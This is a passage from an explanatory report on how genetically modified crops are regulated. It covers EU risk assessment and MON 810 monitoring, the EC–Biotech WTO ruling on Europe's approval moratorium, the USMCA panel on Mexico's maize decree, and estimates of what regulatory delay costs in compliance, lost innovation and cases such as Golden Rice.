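Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. The directive's preamble calls for publicly funded independent research and for access to the relevant material, subject to intellectual property rights. In 2009, 26 American specialists in maize insects complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency that seed companies' contracts prevented independent research on important questions. *Testbiotech comment on draft EU Commission Directive amending Directive 2001/18/EC* (Then and Bauer-Panskus, 2016) called for more mandatory tests and quality control of the data.

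The monitoring of MON 810 supports some of this criticism. The company's laboratory tested 1,480 of about 1,700 European corn borer larvae without controls, which made the results hard to interpret. Results for the Mediterranean corn borers were significantly below both the expected 99% and those of a laboratory strain. The company still saw no sign of growing resistance, arguing that the results showed no trend since 2016 and generally fell within past variation. EFSA wanted each area judged separately against the 99%, and Girona's figure had fallen every year since 2022.

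EFSA's reviewers found these faults because they could see the underlying data, so company authorship did not make the evidence useless. Developer-funded testing also worked for Pioneer's soybean. Enforcement was weaker. Messéan and colleagues noted that several recommendations from earlier years remained unaddressed while the maize stayed on sale.

### Criticisms of the method

Critics of the comparator argue that it reveals differences only in what somebody chose to measure. Inserting a gene can disturb nearby genes or lead the plant to make an unintended protein. Testbiotech cites a 2008 study by Rosati and colleagues, who found that transcription in MON 810 continues past the end of the inserted gene into the maize's own DNA, so the plant could in principle make slightly longer versions of the toxin. Defenders reply that conventional breeding also rearranges DNA, usually without testing,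 and that animals in a whole-grain feeding trial eat any unexpected protein along with the rest. This is a fair answer for large effects, but a 90-day trial in rats could easily miss a small or slow one, and the farmer surveys used for general surveillance are not sensitive enough to fill the gap.

Developers complain instead that the requirements grow without making anyone safer. Since 2013 the EU has required a 90-day rat study for applications to sell food or feed from a newly modified plant. Researchers in GRACE, an EU-funded project, then fed MON 810 to rats for 90 days and for a year. They found no harm and concluded that such trials are useful only when earlier tests give a reason to run them. *Commission Directive (EU) 2018/350* (2018) added the main elements of EFSA's guidance on plants to the law, citing technical progress and experience. Supporters of detailed requirements can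 reply that regulators must also write rules for plants that nobody has made yet.

EFSA now accepts part of the complaint. Messéan and colleagues proposed reducing general surveillance of MON 810 to a better system for farmers' complaints and an annual literature search, and in the same assessment asked for more sensitive resistance tests. For this crop, at least, the rules seem to have required too much open-ended searching and too little work on resistance, a hazard that everyone had identified at the start.

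The third criticism is that assessors present value judgements as science. Assessors' tasks under Annex III include recommending whether a risk is acceptable, but no experiment can establish whether losing one caterpillar in 200 is acceptable. Von Kries and Winter found that assessors and authorities frequently declined to ask for more studies because they considered a risk "negligible" or "tolerable". Von Kries and Winter proposed accepting a remaining risk only in return for a benefit, such as scientific knowledge from a field trial or less environmentally damaging farming from a commercial crop.

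In 2009 EFSA answered a similar charge from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth by saying that its panels state the scientific uncertainties, and the officials and ministers who manage the risk decide what to do about them. This division is sensible, but the directive makes it hard to keep. An authority may consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe, so it has little room to say openly that a small risk is worth taking. Under the directive as adopted in 2001, governments could restrict an approved crop only by citing a risk to health or the environment, so those that disliked a crop for economic or ethical reasons had an incentive to present their objections as doubts about safety.

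## Why did Europe stop approving modified crops, and what did trade panels rule?

After approving a modified crop in October 1998, the European Union (EU) did not approve another until 2004. No law or formal decision declared a halt, and EU officials denied there was one. The United States, Canada and Argentina called the gap a moratorium and took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The resulting case, EC–Biotech, remains the main guide to how far trade law lets a government go in keeping modified crops out.

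### How approvals stopped without a law

Companies at the time applied under a 1990 directive, the forerunner of Directive 2001/18/EC. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) describes the procedure. A company applied in the member state where it first meant to sell the crop, and the authority there assessed the risks. If another member state or the European Commission objected and they could not settle the matter, the decision moved to the EU level. The Commission took advice from a scientific committee and put a draft decision to a committee of national officials. If the officials did not reach a qualified majority, the draft went to the Council, where ministers had three months to decide. If the ministers also failed to decide, the Commission could approve the crop itself, and the authority in the first country then had to give its written consent. The procedure as a whole had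 no time limit.

Each government had votes roughly according to its population. A decision needed 62 of the 87 votes, so governments with 26 votes between them could block it by voting no or abstaining.

By the late 1990s, many Europeans no longer trusted officials who told them a food was safe. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first large cargoes of modified soya reached European ports later that year.

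In June 1999 environment ministers agreed to tighten the 1990 directive. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought the new text did too little about risks to health and the environment. They declared they would "take steps to have any new authorisation" suspended until the EU had full rules on labelling and tracing GMOs. Together they had 30 votes, four more than they needed to block a decision.

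The declaration did not change the law, and authorities went on processing applications without finishing them. Several member states repeatedly asked applicants for more information. Many applicants agreed to meet some of the new directive's requirements early, but once it replaced the old one in October 2002, they all had to update their files and go through assessment again. Some crops got through the entire procedure, but the national authority then withheld its written consent. The Commission could have broken the deadlock by approving crops itself once the ministers' three months had passed, but it approved none.

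The EU had its labelling and tracing rules by late 2003, but governments remained divided. In December the committee voted on imports of a maize made by the Swiss company Syngenta. Six countries voted in favour, six voted against and three abstained, as Scott reported in *No lifting of Euro GM ban yet*. The six in favour held 33 votes between them, barely half of what they needed. Ministers also deadlocked, and in May 2004 the Commission approved the maize on its own authority. By 2006, according to Wüger, every approval since the halt had come from the Commission alone.

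### Bans on crops that the EU had approved

Some governments also kept out crops that the EU had approved before the halt. EU law let a member state provisionally restrict an approved GMO if new information gave it reason to think the product was dangerous. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg used this power to impose nine bans, known as safeguard measures.

Austria, for instance, banned T25, a maize that tolerates a weedkiller, in April 2000. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Plants whether Austria's information changed the original assessment, and in November the committee said it did not. Austria kept the ban. Reviews of the other bans did not find them justified either, but no government withdrew its ban, and the Commission took none of them to court.

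### What the exporters complained about

The three exporting countries began their cases in May 2003. They wanted access to the European market, and the United States was also worried about Europe's influence elsewhere. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the halt had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in modified crops. The EU replied that it was defending every member's right to assess such crops carefully before they went on sale.

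The exporters relied mainly on the WTO's SPS Agreement, which covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and food risks. Article 5.1 requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. Article 2.2 forbids keeping a measure in place without sufficient scientific evidence, though Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. Article 8 and Annex C(1)(a) require governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

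The EU argued that much of its GMO legislation pursued aims outside this agreement, but the panel read the agreement broadly. It counted a modified plant that grows where people do not want it as a possible pest, which brought many environmental risks under the same rules as food safety.

One three-member panel heard all the complaints. It consulted scientists, received more than 3,100 documents and issued its report on 29 September 2006, more than three years after the cases began.

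| Complaint | The EU's defence | The panel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The EU had halted all approvals | There was no halt, only slower work while the law changed | A general de facto moratorium existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and caused undue delay |
| The EU had held up 27 particular products | Each delay had a legitimate reason | Undue delay for 24 of the 27 |
| Six countries had banned approved products | The bans were provisional measures under Article 5.7 | None rested on a risk assessment, and Article 5.7 did not apply |
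| The delays favoured ordinary crops over imported modified ones | Modified and ordinary crops are different products | Argentina had not shown discrimination by origin |

### A halt treated as a delay

The panel concluded that the EU had stopped approvals in practice, through acts and omissions by the five governments, the Commission or both, according to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006). The EU had categorically denied this, according to the US trade representative's office in *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, its account of the case.

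The harder question was whether the halt was itself an SPS measure, which the EU would have had to support with a risk assessment. Wüger explained that because the halt applied to every modified crop, the assessment would have had to cover GMOs as a group, and the panel would have been drawn into the debate over whether they are safe. The panel decided instead that the EU had only postponed its final decisions. It treated the halt as a choice about how to run the approval procedure, so Articles 5.1 and 2.2 did not apply, which left the rule against undue delay.

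No earlier panel had interpreted this rule. The panel read it as forbidding any unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay matters more than its length. A regulator may be cautious and take as long as it reasonably needs to be confident about a product. Waiting two years for a necessary field study could therefore be acceptable, while leaving a complete file untouched for six months could break the rule.

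The EU defended its delays by citing the need for more information, the new legislation it was drafting and the Cartagena Protocol's flexible deadline for decisions. The panel accepted that requests for information could justify a delay, but not that a government could stop making decisions because it expected a better law. Scientific uncertainty did not justify stopping either, because a regulator facing it can still decide to refuse the product, approve it with conditions or approve it for a limited time. The EU could therefore have rejected crops one by one, with reasons that the applicants could challenge, but it could not leave applicants waiting indefinitely.

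Critics thought this ruling was too lenient on the EU. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argued that the halt amounted to a marketing ban on all modified products, though the panel had treated it as a mere procedural delay. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law, the law professor Sungjoon Cho similarly argued that the halt applied approval laws that the panel did regard as SPS measures, so the panel could have tested it against Article 5.1. In Cho's view, the panel avoided a burdensome task by declining to do so.

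For a farmer in Iowa, five years without an answer is much the same as a ban. But ruling only on delay had a practical advantage, because it let the panel tell the EU to make decisions without having trade experts judge the safety of a whole technology. The American farm lobby was content with that. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* argued that approving nine products in four years and then none in five clearly counted as undue delay.

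The panel also had to decide what to do about a moratorium that seemed to have ended. The EU had approved two products in 2004 and argued that the panel should no longer rule on the matter. In its interim report of February 2006, the panel found a breach but made no recommendation. After the exporters objected, the final report told the EU to correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Steve Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American group critical of the ruling, complained that the exporters had pressured the panel into exposing the EU to further litigation, according to GMWatch's *WTO GM ruling threatens precautionary approach* (2006). The exporters never brought a second WTO case over the moratorium, but the ruling gave the United States continuing grounds to complain.

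The panel examined each of the 27 products' files separately and found undue delay in 24. It did not say that the EU should have approved any of the products.

Argentina also argued that the EU had treated imported modified crops less favourably than ordinary European ones. The panel found that Argentina had not shown this was because the crops were foreign, since the EU might have seen a difference in safety. Some trade lawyers objected that the panel had skipped the usual first question of whether modified and ordinary maize are "like" products. Because the panel never answered it, trade law still has no settled equivalent of the comparison between modified and ordinary crops that risk assessors make every day.

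### Why the national bans failed

The bans were clearly SPS measures, so they needed a risk assessment. Austria had also banned MON 810, the pest-resistant maize, and justified the ban in a document that cited laboratory studies. In one, monarch butterfly caterpillars fared badly after eating pollen from Bt maize. In others, researchers fed lacewings, which eat crop pests, either the Bt toxin or prey that had eaten it.

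The panel found that these studies described possible harm without estimating how likely it was in a field. They might contribute to a risk assessment, but did not amount to one. The butterfly study had used a different variety of Bt maize, and the lacewing researchers had written that they could not yet draw conclusions about field conditions. Austria also wrote that the available data did not allow a conclusive assessment of the risk of resistance for some insects, which the panel took as further evidence that Austria had not assessed the risk.

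The EU's main defence was Article 5.7, which sets four conditions for a provisional measure:

- the scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government acts on the relevant information it has;
- it seeks the information needed for a better assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The panel treated Article 5.7 as a qualified right, so the exporters had to show that its conditions were not met. If it were an exception, the government would have had to prove that they were. The exporters used the EU's own documents to make their case. The panel held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. The EU's scientific committees had assessed all the banned products and confirmed those assessments after the bans, so the panel found the evidence sufficient. It also rejected the idea that a more cautious country could call the same evidence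 insufficient. In its view, a country's tolerance for risk affects how it responds to a risk, but scientists can estimate the size of the risk without knowing that tolerance.

The EU could not easily dispute this reasoning, because its lawyers would have had to tell the panel that the Commission's own scientists were wrong.

It did have one useful precedent, a 1998 case about hormone-treated beef in which the WTO's Appellate Body held that responsible governments may act on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. The panel applied this narrowly, requiring the minority view to form part of a risk assessment, and nobody had pointed to such a view in the assessments of T25. Those assessments had found no evidence that the maize was riskier than ordinary maize, so the panel found no rational connection between them and a total ban.

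Critics of the ruling objected that researchers often discover an assessment was inadequate when later work exposes a gap in it, and that this work is seldom itself a new assessment. Under the panel's approach, a country that completed a poor assessment could lose its right to take provisional measures. In an *Amicus Curiae Submission*, academics had made the broader argument to the panel that risk assessment could include qualitative factors and public deliberation.

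The first objection is stronger, and the Appellate Body accepted much of it in 2008, in another round of the beef dispute. It held that a government may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether an objective assessment is still possible. Under that test, Austria could have started from its butterfly study, but it would still have had to look for the missing field evidence and review its ban in light of what it found.

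### What the panel left undecided

The panel said it had not examined whether modified crops are safe in general or whether the EU may require approval before sale. The exporters had challenged how the EU ran its approval procedure, not its right to have one. The Oakland Institute, a Californian think tank, therefore argued that nobody had questioned countries' right to regulate GMOs strictly or to ban particular products under such laws.

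The EU also asked the panel to recognise precaution as a general principle of international law, citing Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, several later treaties, and Australian, Swiss and Indian law. The United States replied that precaution is an "approach" rather than a principle because it has no single agreed wording. The panel noted that no international court had authoritatively settled the matter and that scholars disagreed. Like the Appellate Body in 1998, it declined to take a position. The Appellate Body had, however, found precaution reflected in Article 5.7 and in each member's right to choose its own level of protection, while adding that precaution does not excuse a measure that breaks the agreement's other rules.

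The panel evidently thought people had read too much into its interim report, which environmental groups had published. In an appendix, it expressed "grave concern" that the leak had led them to misread its findings on members' right to take precautions.

### Why the Cartagena Protocol did not help the EU

The Protocol's preamble left open how the Protocol ranks against trade agreements. The panel did not have to decide this, because it excluded the Protocol for a different reason.

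The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties tells interpreters to take account of other rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". In *European Communities* (2006), the WTO panel took "the parties" to mean all WTO members. The United States had not signed the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it, so the panel had no duty to consider it. The Protocol had also come into force only on 11 September 2003, two weeks after the WTO set up the panel.

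The panel defended this reading on grounds of consent, saying it saw no reason why a sovereign state would agree to let a treaty it had rejected affect the meaning of one it had accepted. Critics replied that the rule would exclude almost every environmental treaty, since Taiwan, for example, is a WTO member but cannot join most United Nations treaties. They also noted that in an earlier dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, the Appellate Body had drawn on environmental treaties that the United States had not ratified.

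The critics have a point about the general rule, but a narrower rule that counted only the governments in the dispute would not have helped the EU, because none of the three exporters had joined the Protocol. The panel expressly left open what would happen if all the disputing governments belonged to a treaty and all wanted it considered.

The panel also accepted that a panel may consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word. But it complained that the EU had listed provisions of the Protocol without explaining their relevance, and it did not rely on them. That decision is harder to defend, because the EU had argued that the Protocol's deadlines helped to show what counts as a reasonable time for a decision. The panel was interpreting "undue delay" for the first time and could have explained why those deadlines did not help.

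### Twenty years of status reports

The EU did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report in November 2006. The two sides agreed on a year for compliance, then extended the deadline. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The EU objected, and the following month both sides asked the arbitrator to suspend work. Canada and Argentina kept extending the EU's deadline into 2009. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, both in return for regular talks with the EU on modified crops.

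The United States never settled. It still holds talks with the EU twice a year, and the EU reports to the WTO on the case almost every month. Those reports are a good record of how far approvals have resumed. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), follows individual products through the votes. T25, the maize that Austria banned in 2000, was due for renewal. National officials voted on 12 December 2025 and reached no opinion. An appeal committee also reached no opinion on 27 January 2026, and the Commission renewed the approval on 10 March, 88 days after the first vote.

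Every vote in the EU's May and July reports ended without an opinion, including votes on three products in July, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). The governments are therefore still as deadlocked as they were in 2003, but the Commission now uses its power to approve products when they fail to decide.

The United States says approval still takes too long. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) complains of "undue delays" and of only two authorisations so far that year. The Commission had adopted six decisions by then, four of which renewed old approvals. The EU answers that the 2006 ruling does not cover its approval system.

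Approvals have resumed mainly for imported food and feed. The Commission authorised eight GMOs on one day in November 2019, but none of the decisions allowed planting, as Genetic Literacy Project's *European Union green lights imports of eight GMO crops* shows. National bans also continued. France banned the planting of MON 810 in 2008 and Germany in 2009, well after the panel had ruled against such measures. The EU later gave its members a legal way to opt out of growing approved crops.

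The ruling probably helped imports continue, since the Commission could tell reluctant governments that further delay would break trade law. But approvals had restarted two years before the panel reported, so the ruling cannot have caused the restart, though the pending case may have contributed.

### Mexico's maize decree

The next major ruling came under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), whose chapter on health and safety measures has rules close to those of the SPS Agreement. In February 2023 Mexico's president issued a decree that immediately banned modified maize in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States challenged both measures that August. Mexico was its largest foreign market for maize, worth $5.6 billion in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards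 Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

Mexico argued that other countries' safety assessments did not fit its people. Mexicans eat far more maize than Americans do, much of it as lightly processed dough, so they could take in more of any harmful substance, including residues of the weedkiller glyphosate. Maize also originated in Mexico, and if farmers there planted imported kernels, the engineered genes could spread to the native varieties that indigenous communities grow and regard as part of their culture. Mexico said the treaty's exceptions for public morals, conservation and indigenous rights covered its measures.

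On 20 December 2024 the panel ruled for the United States on all seven claims. Its central finding was that Mexico had not based its measures on international standards or on a risk assessment appropriate to the circumstances. *Excerpt from the Final Report* (2024), from the Canadian campaign group CBAN, reproduces this finding. Mexico had submitted collections of studies, but like Austria it had not used them to estimate how likely the harm was. The panel also rejected the exceptions, but it accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico address them through a proper risk assessment.

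The similarity to the earlier ruling is not surprising. The Swiss trade lawyer Christian Häberli chaired both panels.

Mexico's argument about diet was reasonable, and assessors could have tested it by measuring how much maize people eat and what it contains. Mexico first announced its policy in December 2020, more than two years before the decree at issue, so it had time to start this work. Its argument about native maize was harder to quantify, but assessors could still have estimated how often imported grain ends up in fields and crosses with local plants.

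Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but promised to respect it, according to Opportimes, a Mexican business news site. Mexico had 45 days to comply, and in early February 2025 it declared the disputed measures without effect. In March it amended its constitution to ban the planting of modified maize. The amendment defines such maize much as the Cartagena Protocol would, and it requires an evaluation of all other uses to ensure that they do not threaten health, biosafety or Mexico's heritage. The United States had not challenged Mexico's planting restrictions in the case, so Mexico kept the protection most important to its native varieties even though it gave up the measures that most affected American exporters.

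### What a cautious government may still do

Both panels left governments free to require approval before anyone sells or plants a modified crop. A government may also choose a stricter level of protection than its neighbours. To refuse a crop, it needs an assessment of how likely harm is under local conditions, which can include the views of a scientific minority. The government need not carry out every experiment itself, but it has to do more than collect papers that report possible harm.

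When there is too little evidence for a risk assessment, WTO rules let a government restrict a crop provisionally, but it must then seek the missing evidence and review the restriction. This fits weak precaution well, because uncertainty justifies acting for a time while the government learns more. A government would find it much harder to defend a permanent rule that keeps a crop out until its maker proves it harmless, unless its own risk assessment supported the rule.

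A government may also object to a crop for ethical or religious reasons. In EC–Biotech the panel accepted the EU's argument that one legal requirement can count as two measures if it has two independent purposes. The SPS Agreement requires scientific support only for the part that concerns health or pests, and other trade rules, such as those against discrimination, cover the rest. A government may therefore find it easier to defend a ban on moral grounds than one on health grounds. Mexico's defeat suggests, however, that once a government has justified a measure by health risks, a panel is likely to ask for the risk assessment, even if the government adds cultural reasons.

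The effect of a ruling also depends on who brought the complaint and under which treaty. The EU has faced no retaliation in the twenty years since a panel ruled against it, while Mexico, which sends most of its exports to the United States, withdrew its measures less than seven weeks after losing. The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019, so a government that loses before a WTO panel today can often appeal and leave the case unresolved. Mexico could not do this because the USMCA has no appeal stage.

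## What did the rules cost in delay and lost innovation?

Estimates of what GMO rules cost range from about $50,000 for one crop in one country to hundreds of millions of dollars for a few years' delay. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. A company pays for the studies in its application. While it waits for a decision, it earns nothing from the crop and farmers go without the seed. Other crops are never submitted for approval because nobody expects them to repay the cost of applying. The evidence is strongest on application costs and weakest on the crops that were never submitted, which may well be the largest loss.

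### The price of a dossier

The standard academic estimate of what regulatory approval costs comes from a 2007 study by the economists Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Julian Alston and the plant scientist Kent Bradford. They interviewed scientists and regulatory staff, examined dossiers for new maize traits from the previous ten years, and used cost data that developers supplied. Approval in the main markets cost between $7.1 million and $15.4 million for a pest-resistant maize, and between $6.2 million and $14.5 million for a weedkiller-tolerant one. The costs varied partly because developers had different expectations of which trials and tests would satisfy regulators, according to ISAAA's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007).

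*A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) averages 49 estimates to get $7.8 million for one trait in one market, then multiplies this to get about $55 million for the seven markets that a major crop usually needs. The $55 million is almost certainly too high, because the meta-analysis counts the same experiments many times. Of the 49 estimates, 36 are the low and high figures from the 2007 study, entered separately for two traits in nine markets. The low figure for weedkiller-tolerant maize is $5.91 million in seven of those markets, $6.14 million in the EU and $5.95 million in Canada. If one set of studies costs $5.91 million, and the EU and Canada add $230,000 and $40,000, the total is $6.18 million, which matches the 2007 study's low total for all the markets together. Phillips and Williams did warn that their estimates might not be independent.

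Most of the cost of approval lay in studies that several countries could use, so seeking approval in another country added little if it accepted them. Approval was also far cheaper in some countries than in others. Private developers spent about $90,000 getting pest-resistant cotton approved in China, compared with $2 million in India.

The industry's own figures are higher. CropLife International, the trade association of the large seed and pesticide companies, commissioned two surveys of the cost of bringing one new trait to market, with approval for planting in two countries and for import in at least five. The consultancy Phillips McDougall did the first in 2011, and AgbioInvestor did the second in 2022. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) and AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) summarise them.

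| | Phillips McDougall, 2011 | AgbioInvestor, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies surveyed | 6 | 4 |
| Total cost of a new trait | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory studies and registration | $35.1 million (26%) | $43.2 million (38%) |
| Time from discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

Regulatory spending rose by 23% between the surveys, but inflation could explain most of that if both surveys used current dollars. The extra time is harder to explain. AgroPages reports that the regulatory phase took just over half of the 16.5 years.

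These surveys rely on costs that companies reported to a consultancy working for their trade association, and outsiders cannot check the answers. CropLife Australia (2011) used the first survey to urge governments to revisit their requirements. The surveys also count every regulatory test as a cost of regulation, though a careful company would run some of those tests anyway. Pioneer, for example, might have tested its Brazil-nut soybean just to avoid lawsuits.

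The burden is also not unusual for a product that needs approval. Bueno (2026), in *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M*, cites another AgbioInvestor study for CropLife, which found that a new pesticide costs $307 million and takes 11.4 years to develop. Modified crops look expensive mainly when compared with conventionally bred ones, which most countries let breeders sell with little or no safety review.

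### Waiting for an answer

Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017), in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops*, measured how long approval took in the United States and the EU up to 2015. The average in the EU was 1,763 days, or nearly five years. In the United States it was 1,321 days for applications that began by 1997 and 2,467 days for later ones.

These figures do not show that the EU was faster, because they start at different points. The American figure starts when a developer first asked to run a field trial. The EU figure starts only when a company submitted its file, and since nearly all EU applications were for importing crops, the field trials had already been done elsewhere. The EU average also includes only successful applications, so a crop stuck in the system for fifteen years does not lengthen it until somebody approves the crop.

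The trend within each system is more informative. After 1997, the average American field-trial stage grew from 1,110 to 1,614 days, and the government's review of the finished file grew from 210 to 889 days. Phillipson and Smyth cite an earlier finding that average US approval times more than doubled, from 5.9 months in 1994–99 to 13.6 months in 2000–04, although regulators were not reviewing any new traits. The United States had no general precautionary law for these crops, so approvals can become slow without one. In the EU, the political stage after the scientific opinion took an average of 594 days, about a third of the total, and extra evidence from applicants would have done little to shorten it.

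Several studies suggest that delay costs much more than compliance. Bayer, Norton and Falck-Zepeda (2010) projected the benefits of four modified crops in the Philippines under different assumptions about compliance costs and delay. Phillips and Williams report that even a fourfold increase in compliance costs reduced the net benefits by only 1% for rice and papaya and 7% for a virus-resistant tomato. A one-year delay reduced them by 12% for pest-resistant rice and 36% for the tomato, and a three-year delay by 34% and 93%. Another study put Indian farmers' losses from a two-year delay in approving pest-resistant cotton at more than $100 million.

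Genetically modified canola in Australia is a more recent example. *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, a 2025 opinion article by Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, cites an estimate that delays cost A$485 million and led farmers to apply 6.5 million kilograms more of active pesticide ingredients. But the national regulator had found the canola safe in 2003. State governments then kept it out, officially to protect their export markets, so the loss came from a commercial judgement rather than a demand for more safety evidence.

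All these estimates assume that without the delay the crop would have gone on sale earlier, worked as expected and done no harm. That assumption is reasonable for canola and cotton, which farmers later grew widely, but for the Philippine crops it was a forecast. None of the estimates includes the value of what regulators learned while they waited.

### Why a fixed cost favours large crops

A company pays roughly the same for a dossier whether farmers plant the crop on ten thousand hectares or ten million. Suppose it earns $10 a year per hectare planted, the figure Phillips and Williams use, and has ten years of sales to recover its approval costs. Phillips and Williams put the cost of a first approval in a developing country at $500,000 to $5 million. The last row of the table uses AgbioInvestor's figure for seven markets.

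| Approval cost | Hectares needed each year | Hectares needed at 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 5,000 | 6,200 |
| $5 million | 50,000 | 62,000 |
| $43.2 million | 432,000 | 533,000 |

A maize trait can easily reach half a million hectares, but a vegetable may be grown on only 50,000. Even if every farmer growing that vegetable bought the seed, the company would have to earn about $86 a hectare every year for ten years to recover $43.2 million in approval costs, before interest. Vegetable growers can pay more per hectare than maize growers, but the company must also cover research, breeding and marketing. Allowing for the time approval takes, Phillips and Williams calculated that in at least 40 maize-growing countries, a company would be unlikely to recover even the lowest approval cost within ten years of applying. They argue that engineered crops are often missing from small markets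 because companies never apply for approval, and that few regulators anywhere have explicitly rejected a crop on safety grounds.

Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, added the cost of waiting. They considered gene-edited crops, in which developers alter a plant's own DNA without adding a foreign gene, and asked what a crop must earn if governments regulate it as a GMO or as a conventional variety. They calculated the project's present value, which counts money received later as worth less:

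PV = Σ (B × Pₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

B is the yearly benefit if the whole market adopts the crop, Pₜ is the share of the market that has adopted it by year t, Cₜ is the cost in that year, and r is the interest rate, which they set at 4%. The break-even benefit is the value of B that makes the 30-year total zero. Using AgbioInvestor's costs, they got $31.06 million a year under GMO rules and $11.26 million under conventional rules, a ratio of 2.76. Their two other cases, one based on a survey of experts and one on French wine grapes, gave ratios of 2.48 and 2.71.

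Part of the 2.76 comes from the model's assumption that buyers take up GMOs more slowly, rather than from regulation. The published figures imply that higher costs multiply the required benefit by about 1.66, reaching the market five years later by 1.49, and slower adoption by 1.12. Without the assumption about buyers, the ratio would still be close to 2.5. That ratio depends on the guess that conventional treatment would halve the cost of breeding and field testing and reduce approval costs from $43.2 million to $4.8 million. The US Department of Agriculture's foreign trade service funded the work.

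Fixed costs also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a regulatory department over many products and survive a long wait. Phillips and Williams add that companies treat skill at getting approvals as a trade secret, so newcomers have to learn it for themselves. The industry did become more concentrated. The six companies in the 2011 survey were down to four by 2022, after Bayer bought Monsanto and the seed businesses of Dow and DuPont became Corteva. But the companies had other reasons to merge, including patents and the advantage of selling seeds and pesticides together. The surveys cannot show how much approval costs contributed.

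### Crops that never appeared

In a 2009 study, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett looked for products missing from the market by tracing 558 innovations in product quality, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. These traits might have appealed to shoppers more than pest resistance did. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* reports that these innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined. A second survey found 49 such innovations that developers expected to have ready by 2015.

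Zilberman said the drop seemed most closely linked to the halt in European approvals in 1998 and its effect on regulators elsewhere. The timing fits, but European shoppers turned against modified food at about the same time, and British supermarkets began removing it from their own-brand products. A count of innovations by year cannot separate the effect of the halt from the effect of this consumer rejection. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the study.

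European field trials fell too. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2003 that notifications of new trials had dropped by 76% since 1998. Of the companies and research institutes it surveyed, 39% had cancelled GMO projects, mainly because of the unclear legal situation and uncertain markets. The survey is better evidence than timing alone because it comes from people who made the decisions, but they blamed markets as well as the legal situation.

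The fixed-cost argument should apply most strongly to fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops. In 2010 Jamie Miller and Kent Bradford concluded that steep regulatory costs were the primary barrier to modified specialty crops, because companies sell too little seed to recover them (Biofortified, 2010). Regulators also assess each insertion of a gene separately, so a breeder who inserts the same gene into a second kind of lettuce may need another dossier. Specialty crops also face obstacles apart from regulation, because their markets are small and divided and their breeders often need licences for patented techniques. A few products still gained approval, including slower-browning apples, which American regulators cleared in 2015.

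The best-known European case is a starch potato for industrial use. Its developer applied in 1996 and waited more than 13 years for permission to plant it. In 2012 the German company BASF announced it would move its plant science headquarters to the United States. An opinion article in Policy Options attributes the move to regulatory delay and reports several hundred lost jobs. In its announcement, BASF gave a broader reason, which was a lack of acceptance by consumers, farmers and politicians.

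### Lost exports

American officials estimated that Europe's halt cost about $300 million a year in lost maize exports. Exports also depend on harvests, prices and exchange rates, so Anne-Célia Disdier and Lionel Fontagné (2010) tried to isolate the effect of the rules. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries from factors such as their size and distance, and compared its predictions with actual trade. They found that the measures condemned in the WTO case had reduced the complaining countries' exports of affected products.

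Traders can sell maize elsewhere, perhaps at a lower price, so the value of lost exports to Europe isn't the same as lost income. The lost exports also include sales that fell through because European food companies stopped buying modified ingredients. An importer might have avoided American maize even if the EU had approved every variety in the cargo.

### Golden Rice

The largest claims about the harm caused by precaution concern Golden Rice, which makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make infections more likely to kill them. Researchers announced the first version of the rice in 2000 and a version with much more beta-carotene in 2005.

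Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. In their model, approval is hard to reverse, so a rational government waits until the benefits exceed the costs by a margin. Taking the health benefits as given, they calculated that the government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year to explain the wait. People often mistakenly quote this figure as the value of the lost benefits.

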